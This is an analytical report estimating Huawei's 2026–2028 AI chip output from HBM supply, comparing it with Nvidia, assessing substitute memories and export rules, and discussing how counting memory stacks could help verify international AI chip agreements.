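Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chip output from the supply of HBM. Its model starts with SemiAnalysis' forecast, in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), that CXMT will go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates, so the average for the year is much lower than 30,000. It also assumes a five-month lag from wafer to finished chip, so chips finished in 2026 use wafers from about August 2025 to July 2026. Together, these two assumptions cut Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would be if CXMT ran at the full rate all year. The model in effect counts about 90,000 wafers instead of 360,000.

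Wang and colleagues estimate that 35 percent of CXMT's HBM dies work and 70 percent of its stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. A wafer has room for roughly 530 HBM dies of the size used in Nvidia's Blackwell, enough for 66 stacks of eight layers. At that yield, about 16 of those stacks would work, so 90,000 wafers would produce around 1.5 million working stacks.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for supply, and all of XMC's output, which is a tenth of CXMT's. Huawei's share comes to about 1.2 million stacks. Each Ascend 950DT uses four stacks, so if a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, Huawei ends up with about 250,000 working chips. This reconstruction is rough, since CXMT's dies may be larger than the ones in Blackwell, but the result is close to Epoch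 AI's estimate of 240,000.

The last step converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's 8-bit arithmetic speed by that of an H100. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100. The older 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a ratio of about 0.77 for the 910C.

Chinese HBM goes into only a small part of Huawei's 2026 output. The table combines Epoch AI's chip counts with these ratios and with each chip's rated memory bandwidth:

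| Source of memory | Chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents (arithmetic) | H100-equivalents (bandwidth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | 360,000 |
| Stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 | 410,000 |
| CXMT and XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | 290,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
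| Total | | 1.5 million | about 870,000 | about 1.2 million |

Epoch AI puts the total at 880,000 H100-equivalents, measured by arithmetic performance. Chips with foreign HBM account for more than 40 percent of that, and most of the foreign HBM comes from a stockpile that will soon run out. Chips without HBM make up half the total number but provide less than a third of the memory bandwidth.

### Why Nvidia is so far ahead

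Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips are also nearly seven times as powerful on average, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. Even at the end of the estimate's range most favorable to Huawei, it would produce only 6 percent as much.

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, and no stockpile, smuggled memory or slower substitutes, the gap would be far wider. Epoch AI splits it into the amount of usable memory each company has and the amount of computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

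| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Arithmetic speed per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total arithmetic speed | almost 200× | about 100× |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT puts more wafers into HBM and wastes fewer of them, but Nvidia's processors pull further ahead. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which makes Huawei's logic dies, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. Huawei plans to quadruple its chips' speed between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, which are harder to make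 without defects. Nvidia can also enlarge its packages, and it expects to start stacking logic dies in 2028.

Counting in doublings shows how much each factor contributes to the gap. In 2026, Nvidia's advantage is about six doublings in memory and one and a half in computing power per gigabyte. In 2028, it is about three and a half in memory and a little over three in computing power per gigabyte. Processors therefore account for a minor part of the gap in 2026 and nearly half of it in 2028.

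Epoch AI assumes that HBM will still limit the number of Ascend chips Huawei can make in 2028, so extra stacks would let it make more, though each stack would add much less computing power than it would in an Nvidia chip. Huawei could put less memory in each chip, but it would then need more logic dies, and SMIC's output might become the limit.

To test how much memory matters, Epoch AI supposes that in 2028 Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese makers. Huawei would then have eleven times its domestic supply, about as much usable memory as Nvidia. Its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, still only 11 percent of Nvidia's. The remaining gap comes from the processors. The test also assumes that SMIC could make enough processors, which would mean about 11 million chips if the Ascend 960 is twice as fast as the 950, as Huawei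 plans.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, and bandwidth is more relevant to running agents. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would ship the bandwidth of 300,000 H100s in 2026 (1.4 percent of Nvidia's total) and 2.8 million in 2028 (3.2 percent). Its shares for arithmetic would be about 0.5 and 1 percent. Memory supply would still be the larger part of the bandwidth gap in 2028, accounting for a factor of 11, while other differences account for a factor of 2.9.

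The 2028 figures depend heavily on the Rubin Ultra, a chip Nvidia has not finished designing. Epoch AI assumes it will have 256 gigabytes of HBM. If Nvidia used 192 gigabytes and kept the chip's speed the same, it would get a third more computing power per gigabyte. Nvidia's better software probably widens the real gap in both years.

Expanding Chinese memory production faster after 2028 would help, but not enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would still make about seven times as much, even if its output stopped growing in 2028.

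### Rival estimates

In its much higher estimate of February 2026, AI Frontiers described China's 7 million HBM units as "dies", but its figure of 600,000 AI chips fits only if the units are finished stacks. At eight stacks per chip, with 70 percent of chips working, 7 million stacks would give 612,500 working chips. Seven million individual memory dies would make only 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for about 77,000 working chips.

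Seven million stacks is hard to reconcile with CXMT's capacity. At 16 working stacks per wafer, CXMT would need more than 35,000 HBM wafers a month throughout the year, and it is not expected to reach 30,000 until December. The figure of 875,000 stacks is much closer to Epoch AI's estimate, so someone may have mistaken a count of dies for a count of stacks.

Other forecasts differ in what they cover. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report from 2025, says Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million logic dies in 2026. That is enough for 800,000 chips with two dies each, or about 700,000 if 100,000 of them used four dies, as Huawei reportedly intended. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, based one forecast on the highest public estimates of Huawei's capacity and doubled it for a second. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market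 2026* (2026) counts chips from all Chinese companies.

| Source | What it counts | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Huawei, with no foreign HBM | 250,000–300,000 |
| Gulf News | Huawei's plan | about 700,000–800,000 |
| McGuire | Huawei | 1 million, or 2 million in the high case |
| AI Frontiers | All chips with Chinese HBM | about 600,000 |
| DIGITIMES | All Chinese companies | 2.1 million, more than half from Huawei |
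| Epoch AI | Huawei, with all kinds of memory | 1.5 million |

The lowest and highest figures for Huawei are more consistent than they appear. Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million Chinese HBM stacks and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei has since decided to use slower memory in half its chips. Excluding those chips and the ones that use foreign HBM, Epoch AI's estimate is 240,000 chips, slightly below that of Patel and colleagues. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei makes only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

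Estimates for Huawei also leave out part of China's production. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had made about 904,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips by early 2026, with Huawei accounting for roughly 700,000. The chip designer Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026 but, according to Tom's Hardware, would have to compete for both SMIC's production and HBM.

### What has Huawei actually shipped?

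Reports from later in 2026 describe a shortage but do not give the number of chips shipped. In August, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the 910C had sold out. In September, *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Huawei could not meet demand at home and was limiting sales abroad. Soon afterwards, Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026). Because Nvidia's Chinese sales had collapsed, this comparison is little evidence of Huawei's output.

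The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's total. But half of Epoch's total is Huawei's reported production target for the 950PR, so the two figures aren't fully independent.

The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks doubtful. CXMT would have had to start the memory wafers for them by about July, but in June Wang and colleagues believed that it was still struggling to make eight-layer HBM3 reliably. In November, Downing still saw no volume production in China. If Huawei gets only half as many of these chips, its total falls by about 7 percent, but its gap with Nvidia doubles to nearly 400 times if only chips with Chinese HBM are counted.

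Prices also suggest that HBM is scarcer than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch guessed that a 950DT would cost $20,000, which would give it as much bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 Nvidia B300. By September, Huawei was asking more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review, so the 950DT offers only a little over half the B300's bandwidth per dollar.

### How much of the shortfall did the rule cause?

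Patel and colleagues give the largest estimate of what China lost. They calculated how many chips Huawei could make if it had enough HBM for every logic die available to it. In 2025 it would have made 1.175 million chips instead of 805,000, and in 2026 it would make more than 5 million 910Cs instead of 300,000.

Five million 910Cs would have the computing power of about 3.8 million H100s, or a sixth of Nvidia's expected output. But Huawei probably couldn't have bought the 40 million stacks of memory they would need. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia imply that the whole world will use about 90 million stacks in 2026, though most of those hold at least twice as much as the stacks in a 910C.

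SMIC would also have struggled to supply the processors. A wafer holds about 80 dies the size of those in a 910C, and each chip needs two. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If 40 percent of the dies worked, 5 million chips would take up more than 40 percent of that capacity. If only 20 percent worked, the chips would take up nearly all of it, leaving little for phones or other AI companies.

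Some evidence suggests that processors are already scarce. The 950PR doesn't use HBM, yet Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's target of 750,000 chips depends on SMIC's capacity and will probably fall short of demand. McGuire suspects that SMIC has trouble making powerful AI chips at scale, since the 950 is slower at arithmetic than the 910C, many of whose dies came from TSMC. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used smaller dies in the 950 because a larger share of them would work.

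On the other hand, Stan reports that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM. Huawei would have little reason to do this unless it expected to have processors to go with the memory. Both parts can be scarce at once, since the supply of HBM limits how many chips can use it, while SMIC's production limits the total number of chips.

The lowest reasonable estimate of the loss so far is close to zero. By Patel and colleagues' figures, Samsung sold China 4.4 million stacks before December 2024. If those sales began in January, they averaged 400,000 a month, and the 7 million stacks sold in December equaled more than 17 months of purchases. If Chinese companies had kept buying at that monthly rate, the rule would not have left them with less memory until about mid-2026. But demand for AI chips has grown quickly since 2024, so they would almost certainly have bought more.

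For a middle estimate, suppose Huawei could have bought a tenth of the world's HBM in 2026, or about 9 million stacks. At four stacks per chip, and with the same packaging losses as before, it could have made 1.8 million more 950DTs. These would have added the arithmetic of about 900,000 H100s and the bandwidth of 2.2 million. At a 40 percent yield, SMIC could have made the logic dies with about a ninth of its advanced capacity. Huawei's output would have doubled in arithmetic and nearly tripled in bandwidth. In a shortage, the extra stacks would mostly have come from other buyers, so Nvidia and its competitors would have made fewer chips.

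The rule has such a large effect only because China started making HBM late. At the end of 2025, CXMT used less than 2 percent of its wafers for HBM. According to Wang and colleagues, it had good commercial reasons, since ordinary DRAM earned higher margins and produced more than three times as many bits per wafer. CXMT did not mention HBM in its plans for the 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) it wanted to raise on the stock market.

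CXMT's low yield also limits supply. If it matched SK Hynix's 70 percent, the same wafers would supply enough memory for about 670,000 Huawei chips instead of 240,000. American policy causes part of that difference too, but through the controls on equipment rather than the ban on selling HBM. The ban probably gave CXMT more reason to invest.

The blame therefore can't be divided into percentages that add up to 100. Either legal imports or an earlier start by CXMT would have relieved much of the same shortage. Neither would have fixed the weakness of Huawei's processors, which McGuire attributes mainly to American and allied controls on chipmaking tools. The H100-equivalent figures may also overstate the processors' performance. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100, although it is rated at 77 percent.

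Foreign processors could also make up for the loss. McGuire calculates that 3 million Nvidia H200s, which the United States now allows under licence, would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. As of April, ChinaTalk still considered the H200 orders unconfirmed. It estimated that China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of them rented from data centres abroad.

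The loss in 2027 will depend mostly on CXMT, because Huawei will no longer have the stockpile that supplied most of its HBM chips in 2026. If CXMT expands as Wang and colleagues expect, about four times as many Chinese HBM wafers will reach finished chips as in 2026, which would roughly replace the stockpile. If CXMT falls six months behind, Huawei will probably make fewer chips with HBM in 2027 than in 2026, unless smuggling grows.

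## Can AI chips do without high-bandwidth memory?

AI chips can do without HBM for prefill, and Huawei already sells one that apparently does. For decode, the alternatives now on sale are either much slower than HBM or far more expensive for the same capacity. Software can cut a model's memory needs by three quarters or more, but chips with HBM benefit at least as much.

### Huawei's two versions of the Ascend 950

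The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech for Huawei, Xu (2025) presented the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems and the 950DT for decode and training. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory and reads 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT has 144 gigabytes and reads 4 terabytes per second. Tom's Hardware lists lower figures for the Atlas 350, a card that uses the 950PR, at 112 gigabytes and 1.4 terabytes per second. Huawei also sells a server with eight 950DTs that have only 96 gigabytes each. The first computing cluster with 950DTs began operating in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

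Huawei calls both kinds of memory HBM. Xu described HiBL 1.0, the kind used in the 950PR, as a low-cost design of Huawei's own. But Huawei has not disclosed where or how it makes either kind, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026).

Epoch AI infers that HiBL 1.0 is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones. In an image that supposedly shows the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the logic dies for the short wires HBM needs. The chip was also in mass production in early 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR. Epoch AI says CXMT may instead have designed a custom memory that follows no standard. The inference is reasonable, but confirming it would take a teardown like the one TechInsights did of the 910C.

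The slower memory suits the 950PR fairly well because its processor is slow too. The chip has 60 percent more memory than the H100 but only about half its 8-bit arithmetic speed and about half its bandwidth, so both chips need roughly 600 operations per byte read from memory to keep their processors busy. The same memory would hold back a faster processor far more. Nvidia's B300 needs nearly 1,700 4-bit operations per byte with its own memory and would need more than 8,000 with the 950PR's.

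Cheap memory can even be good value for a buyer who can get enough processors. TrendForce gives prices of more than 80,000 yuan for a 950PR card and more than 250,000 for a 950DT, so three 950PRs cost about as much as one 950DT. Together, the three have slightly more bandwidth than the 950DT and more than twice its memory and arithmetic speed. But they need three times as many logic dies, which SMIC may struggle to supply, and they can draw 1,800 watts. Splitting a model across cards also wastes some of their bandwidth.

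### Other kinds of memory

A simple calculation gives an idea of what slower memory costs. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes if each weight has 4 bits, and in decode a chip must read all of it for each token. Dividing the chip's bandwidth by 35 gigabytes gives the most tokens per second it could produce for one user, ignoring the KV cache:

| Product | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Most tokens per second | Best use |
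|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | HBM | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 114 | Decode and training |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | GDDR7 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 51 | Prefill and smaller models |
| Ascend 950PR | Probably similar to LPDDR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 46 | Prefill and recommendations |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | LPDDR5X | 128 GB | 0.27 TB/s | 8 | Desktop use by one person |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | Other limits apply | Very fast decode |

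LPDDR is the easiest substitute for China to obtain. *China's CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production Ahead Of Samsung & SK Hynix* (Killian, 2026) reports that CXMT was the first company to produce the newest generation, LPDDR6. *华为最强芯片* (快科技, 2026) lists it at 16 gigabytes per package and 12.8 gigabits per second on each data wire. Each wire is 60 percent faster than in the HBM4 standard, but an LPDDR package has far fewer wires. Matching the 950DT's bandwidth would take 2,500 data wires, or about 26 packages with 96 wires each. LPDDR6 is also expensive for now, and 快科技 expects phone makers to use it only in their top models.

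GDDR, the memory in graphics cards, sends data even faster over each wire but uses more energy per bit. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 gets slightly more bandwidth from it than the 950PR gets from HiBL 1.0. Nvidia also planned the Rubin CPX, a GDDR chip specifically for prefill. In *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, Convequity expected it in late 2026. Nvidia buys more HBM than anyone else, so its plan suggests that using cheaper memory for prefill makes sense even without export controls.

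SRAM, which is memory on the logic die itself, is extremely fast but takes up so much silicon that few models fit on one chip. Adiletta and colleagues calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model needs four of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips or hundreds of Groq's smaller ones. In 16-bit form, the same model fits on two H100s. An SRAM design therefore replaces scarce high-bandwidth memory with a great deal of advanced logic, which China also lacks.

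Chips that rely on SRAM may also be losing their speed advantage. The Context's *Xiaomi pushed a 1T model to 1000 tokens/s* (2026) describes how Xiaomi ran a sparse trillion-parameter model at 1,000 tokens per second on a single server with eight ordinary GPUs. Such servers normally use HBM, so the result reduces the need for SRAM but not for HBM.

High-bandwidth flash stacks the kind of memory used in storage drives, much as HBM stacks DRAM. *Hardware-managed heterogeneous high-bandwidth memory and flash in LLM inference systems* (2026), from the University of Oxford, puts its capacity per stack at 16 times HBM's, with similar bandwidth. But some reads take so long that the processor sits idle. Adding HBM and predicting which data the processor would need made the system 2.79 times as fast as one with flash alone. The best version still used HBM but could run much larger models on one chip.

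Flash also wears out as a chip writes to it. Legtchenko and colleagues, who saw no viable alternative to HBM in January 2025, point out that decode reads more than 1,000 bytes for every byte it writes. Model weights rarely change, so they could go in flash, but the KV cache is a poor fit because it grows with every token. High-bandwidth flash is not yet an established product, though SanDisk and SK Hynix agreed in 2025 to develop a common standard for it.

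CXMT is also working on customised DRAM that it would stack in three dimensions, possibly with the processor. Sohail (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions*, relays a South Korean report that Chinese companies have samples and active customer projects. The article gives no bandwidth or capacity figures, and it is unclear whether the memory can match HBM or what share of the output will work.

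Huawei's research suggests that such designs may end up as another form of HBM. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026) reports that Huawei and CXMT will present memory research at a chip conference in February 2027. Faisal's *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (2026) reports that Huawei's design has 4,096 data wires, twice as many as HBM4, and joins five layers by bonding whole wafers together.

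A manufacturer that bonds whole wafers can't discard bad dies before stacking them. If 80 percent of the dies in each of five layers worked, only a third of the stacks would work, unless spare circuits could repair the others. If 35 percent of the dies worked, as Wang and colleagues estimate for CXMT's HBM dies, about one stack in 200 would work.

### Software that needs less memory

The simplest way to reduce a model's memory needs is to store each weight in fewer bits. In TrendForce's example, 4-bit weights shrink a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to 35. At that size, one 950PR could produce up to 46 tokens per second for a single user, close to the 48 that two H100s could produce with 16-bit weights. But with 4-bit weights, the two H100s could produce 191. Fewer bits can make a model less accurate, though DeepSeek uses 4-bit weights in its V4 models for both rollouts and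 ordinary use, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Beats Everyone To DeepSeek V4 With Day-0 Blackwell Support*.

Developers can also shrink the KV cache. 4o4 AI, summarising a post by Nvidia, reports that DeepSeek V4 needs 90 percent less cache memory than DeepSeek-V3.2, partly because it combines the entries for each group of tokens into one. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for Huawei's chips. Longer contexts can cancel the saving. V4 accepts up to a million tokens, and a full context would take as much cache memory as 100,000 tokens did in V3.2.

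Idle caches can be moved out of HBM to solid-state drives, but drives are too slow to supply decode directly. The Chinese developer MiniMax moved the caches of its M4 model to drives to get around the limited HBM of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. MiniMax reported 1,589 tokens per second per chip, about the same as rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). The models differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about the chips themselves. Nvidia reached almost 3,500 tokens per second per GB300 chip with DeepSeek V4, according to Wccftech. Huawei has reportedly been designing its own drive to reduce its need for HBM (Wccftech, *Huawei Is Reportedly Designing an ‘AI Memory’ That Could Replace HBM*).

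Sparse models save bandwidth because they divide most of their weights into "experts" and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so a chip serving one user reads about 6 percent of the weights. With many users, different tokens need different experts, so the chip reads nearly all of them.

Operators get around this by spreading the experts over many chips and sending each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. In early 2025, DeepSeek's service decoded on groups of 144 H800s, with two experts per layer on each chip. Each chip read few weights, applied them to tokens from the whole group, and produced about 1,850 tokens per second. The method does not reduce the total memory needed to store the model.

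Epoch AI thinks this approach could suit Huawei, which plans systems of up to 8,192 chips. According to Huawei, 96 percent of the messages between chips are only two bytes long, so the speed of sending each message matters more than the capacity of the links. But Huawei has not published the network measurements that outsiders would need to judge such a large system.

The most direct way to save HBM is to run prefill and decode on separate hardware. Decode used about 58 percent of the hardware running DeepSeek's service in February 2025, so using slower memory in the prefill servers would have cut the number of chips with HBM by about 42 percent. In Gao and colleagues' tests, separating the two stages also made rollouts 3 to 21 percent faster.

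However, specialised decode chips could increase demand for fast memory. Adiletta and colleagues simulated one that produced up to 18.6 times as many tokens as H100s under the same power limit. Their design uses a new form of HBM with less capacity and more bandwidth per gigabyte, so it would still depend on companies that can stack DRAM.

Chips with better memory can use all of this software too, and some of it may help Nvidia more. The B300 leads the 950DT by much more in arithmetic speed than in bandwidth, so its advantage would grow from two times to almost seven times if software cut memory traffic until arithmetic limited both chips. China could still use such software to run more AI on the memory it has, even as its chips fell further behind Nvidia's.

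### Would an export rule catch the substitutes?

Both LPDDR and GDDR fall well below the American limit on bandwidth density, which is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An LPDDR6 package with 96 data wires delivers about 150 gigabytes per second, so it would need a licence only if it covered less than 75 square millimetres. A typical GDDR7 package delivers 112 gigabytes per second and would need a licence only if it covered less than 56 square millimetres. Packages of both kinds normally cover more than 100 square millimetres.

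| Substitute | Above the density limit? | Main makers or developers |
|---|---|---|
| LPDDR6 | No | CXMT, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron |
| GDDR7 | No | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron |
| SRAM | Not sold separately | TSMC and other makers of advanced logic |
| High-bandwidth flash | Yes, if the rule covers flash | SanDisk, SK Hynix |
| CXMT's stacked DRAM | Probably | CXMT |

GDDR7 is the easiest alternative to restrict, because the three companies that dominate HBM also make most GDDR7. But a ban would affect ordinary graphics cards, whereas the HBM rule affects almost nobody outside AI. High-bandwidth flash could be as dense as HBM, but BIS wrote the rule with DRAM in mind and might need to state that it also covers flash. SRAM doesn't need a separate memory rule, because the limits on finished chips and chipmaking tools already apply to the logic dies that contain it.

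Lowering the density limit to include LPDDR6 would achieve little, because a ban on sales cannot stop China from using memory it makes itself. Only controls on equipment could restrict production by the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Such controls are harder to use against LPDDR than HBM because LPDDR doesn't need through-silicon vias.

By relying on such memory, China mainly loses decode speed. The 950PR has 60 percent less bandwidth than the 950DT, and large buyers still pay more to avoid that loss. TrendForce cites a report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, mostly to run models, although each costs about three times as much as a 950PR.

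## Could counting memory stacks show how many AI chips exist?

Counting memory stacks could show roughly how many new AI chips the world makes each year, and it would make a large production line hard to hide. But errors in factory records could conceal more than 100,000 chips a year, and the count would leave out chips that already exist. Several proposals for international agreements would track AI chips, and one would also monitor HBM factories, but nobody appears to have worked out in detail how to account for memory stacks.

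### How a memory account would work

The idea comes from nuclear inspections. A plant that handles plutonium declares what it had at the start of a period, what it has received or produced since, what it has shipped or thrown away, and what it has left. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the declaration against their own measurements. If the plant should have more plutonium than they can find, they call the difference "material unaccounted for". Because of measurement errors, the difference is almost never zero, so the inspectors have to decide when it is too large to be an error.

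The same sum for HBM would be:

> unaccounted stacks = (opening stock + working stacks produced) − (stacks in registered chips + scrap + other uses + closing stock)

The figures in this example are invented:

| Item | Stacks (millions) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 6.0 |
| Working stacks produced during the year | 40.0 |
| **Total to account for** | **46.0** |
| Inside registered AI chips | 35.0 |
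| Scrap, mostly from failed packaging | 2.0 |
| Other uses | 0.8 |
| Closing stock | 7.0 |
| **Total accounted for** | **44.8** |
| **Unaccounted for** | **1.2** |

The missing 1.2 million stacks are 3 percent of the year's production. They could supply 150,000 chips with eight stacks each, or 240,000 H100s, which use five. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, that many H100s would pass the European Union's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 hours. Real production is higher than in the example. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world will use about 90 million stacks in 2026, and 3 percent of that is 2.7 million.

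A gap of this size wouldn't prove that anyone had built secret chips. Stacks spend weeks in storage, in packaging plants and in transit, so the account has to include millions that are not yet in a registered chip. If the memory plants closed their books a week later than everyone else, about 770,000 stacks would seem to be missing.

### What inspectors would need to see

American export rules already contain a small memory account, in the exception for older HBM, which tolerates up to 1 percent of the stacks going missing. In the invented example, that tolerance would be 400,000 stacks, or 50,000 eight-stack chips. A worldwide account would need checks at three kinds of site:

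| Site | What inspectors would count | How an operator might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Memory plants | Wafers started, dies that pass testing, base dies received, finished stacks, rejects | Record good stacks as rejects |
| Packaging plants | Stacks and logic dies received, chips shipped, failed packages | Record good chips as failures |
| Data centres | Chips by model and serial number, broken chips, chips moved elsewhere | Register chips that are really somewhere else |

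*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors check a random sample of the chips on a register, rather than every chip in a data centre. If 1 percent of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip.

Broken chips need as much attention as working ones, because a chip can fail while its memory is still good. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) includes a draft treaty that counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and forbids salvaging parts without permission.

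Inspectors would need cameras and seals inside the memory plants, because watching the factory gates would not be enough. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle leaving certain plants that was large enough to carry a missile. But the 1.2 million missing stacks in the example would fit into a fifth of a cubic metre without their wrapping. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Ansari thinks hardware rules for AI should aim for the IAEA's standard of making tampering evident rather than impossible.

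### How much could a plant hide behind its yield?

Suppose inspectors can count the wafers entering a memory plant but have to trust the company about how much of its output works. The plant could then understate its yield and keep the extra stacks:

> hidden stacks = potential stacks × (true yield − declared yield)

Potential stacks are the number the plants would make if every die and every stack worked. At a yield of 70 percent, making 40 million working stacks requires about 57 million potential ones. If the true yield were 72 percent, the plants could hide 1.1 million stacks, enough for about 143,000 eight-stack chips. That is nearly as large as the whole gap in the example.

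China's HBM output is small, but at present it would be the hardest to verify, because a plant with a low yield can hide a larger share of its output. Reuters' sources put CXMT's yield for HBM3E at 20 to 30 percent. A company that declared 20 percent but achieved 30 could hide a third of its output. The 90,000 wafers behind the estimate of Huawei's 2026 supply could hold about 5.9 million potential stacks, so a ten-point gap would amount to about 590,000 stacks. Before packaging losses, that is enough for nearly 150,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, which use four stacks each.

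If each potential stack failed independently, chance would typically change the year's output by only about 3,500 stacks out of 40 million. Output is hard to estimate because yields rise as engineers fix problems, and outsiders can't easily tell an old yield figure from a current one.

Inspectors could count the rejects themselves instead of relying on the yield, retesting a random sample and watching the plant destroy the rest. They would have to do this for individual dies as well as finished stacks, since a plant could build extra stacks from dies it had reported as bad. Some rejects would also be usable. A stack that is too slow for Nvidia might be good enough for a less demanding chip. Memory makers would probably resist such close inspection, because their yields and test results are valuable to competitors.

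Even with honest records, the account needs a margin for error. Suppose the standard error of the final figure is 1 percent of production, or 400,000 stacks. To limit false alarms to one year in 20, inspectors would have to ignore any gap smaller than about 660,000 stacks. They would then have a 95 percent chance of detecting hidden production only if it reached about 1.3 million stacks, enough for 165,000 chips with eight stacks each. If inspectors could reduce the error to 0.1 percent, they would have the same chance of detecting about 16,500 hidden chips.

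Nuclear inspectors also find that a small percentage error can hide a dangerous amount of material at a large plant. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 percent error is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and surprise visits, and a count of memory stacks would need similar checks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which contain only 80 stacks, and no count of 40 million stacks could be accurate enough to reveal a group that small.

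### What existing proposals would count

Most proposals for international agreements count finished AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that six would track chip production and seven would keep a register of where chips are. Their comparison has no category for counting memory. They propose following each AI chip from fabrication to a supervised data centre, and they mention the three HBM makers only to show how few companies inspectors would have to watch.

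Scher and Thiergart's register would also list finished chips, with their owners and locations. They think governments could set it up in less than a year. They would start tracking new chips at the factories that fabricate the most advanced ones, of which there are fewer than 20. They would also track critical equipment, such as extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, to prevent secret production.

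*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on how chips are used. In its "compute accounting", inspectors check whether the work a data centre declares adds up to the total its chips could have done, which they estimate from measurements such as power use. This method counts processing work, though inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody was hiding chips. Baker's earlier *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes "AI chip accounting", which is closer to nuclear accounting. Governments declare the location, specifications and identifier of each leading AI chip, as well as the machines used to make these chips.

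According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) combines production tracking and a location register for AI chips with inspections of chip factories. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) also want inspectors to check chip identifiers in data centres, and they cite arms treaties that let inspectors count the warheads on deployed missiles.

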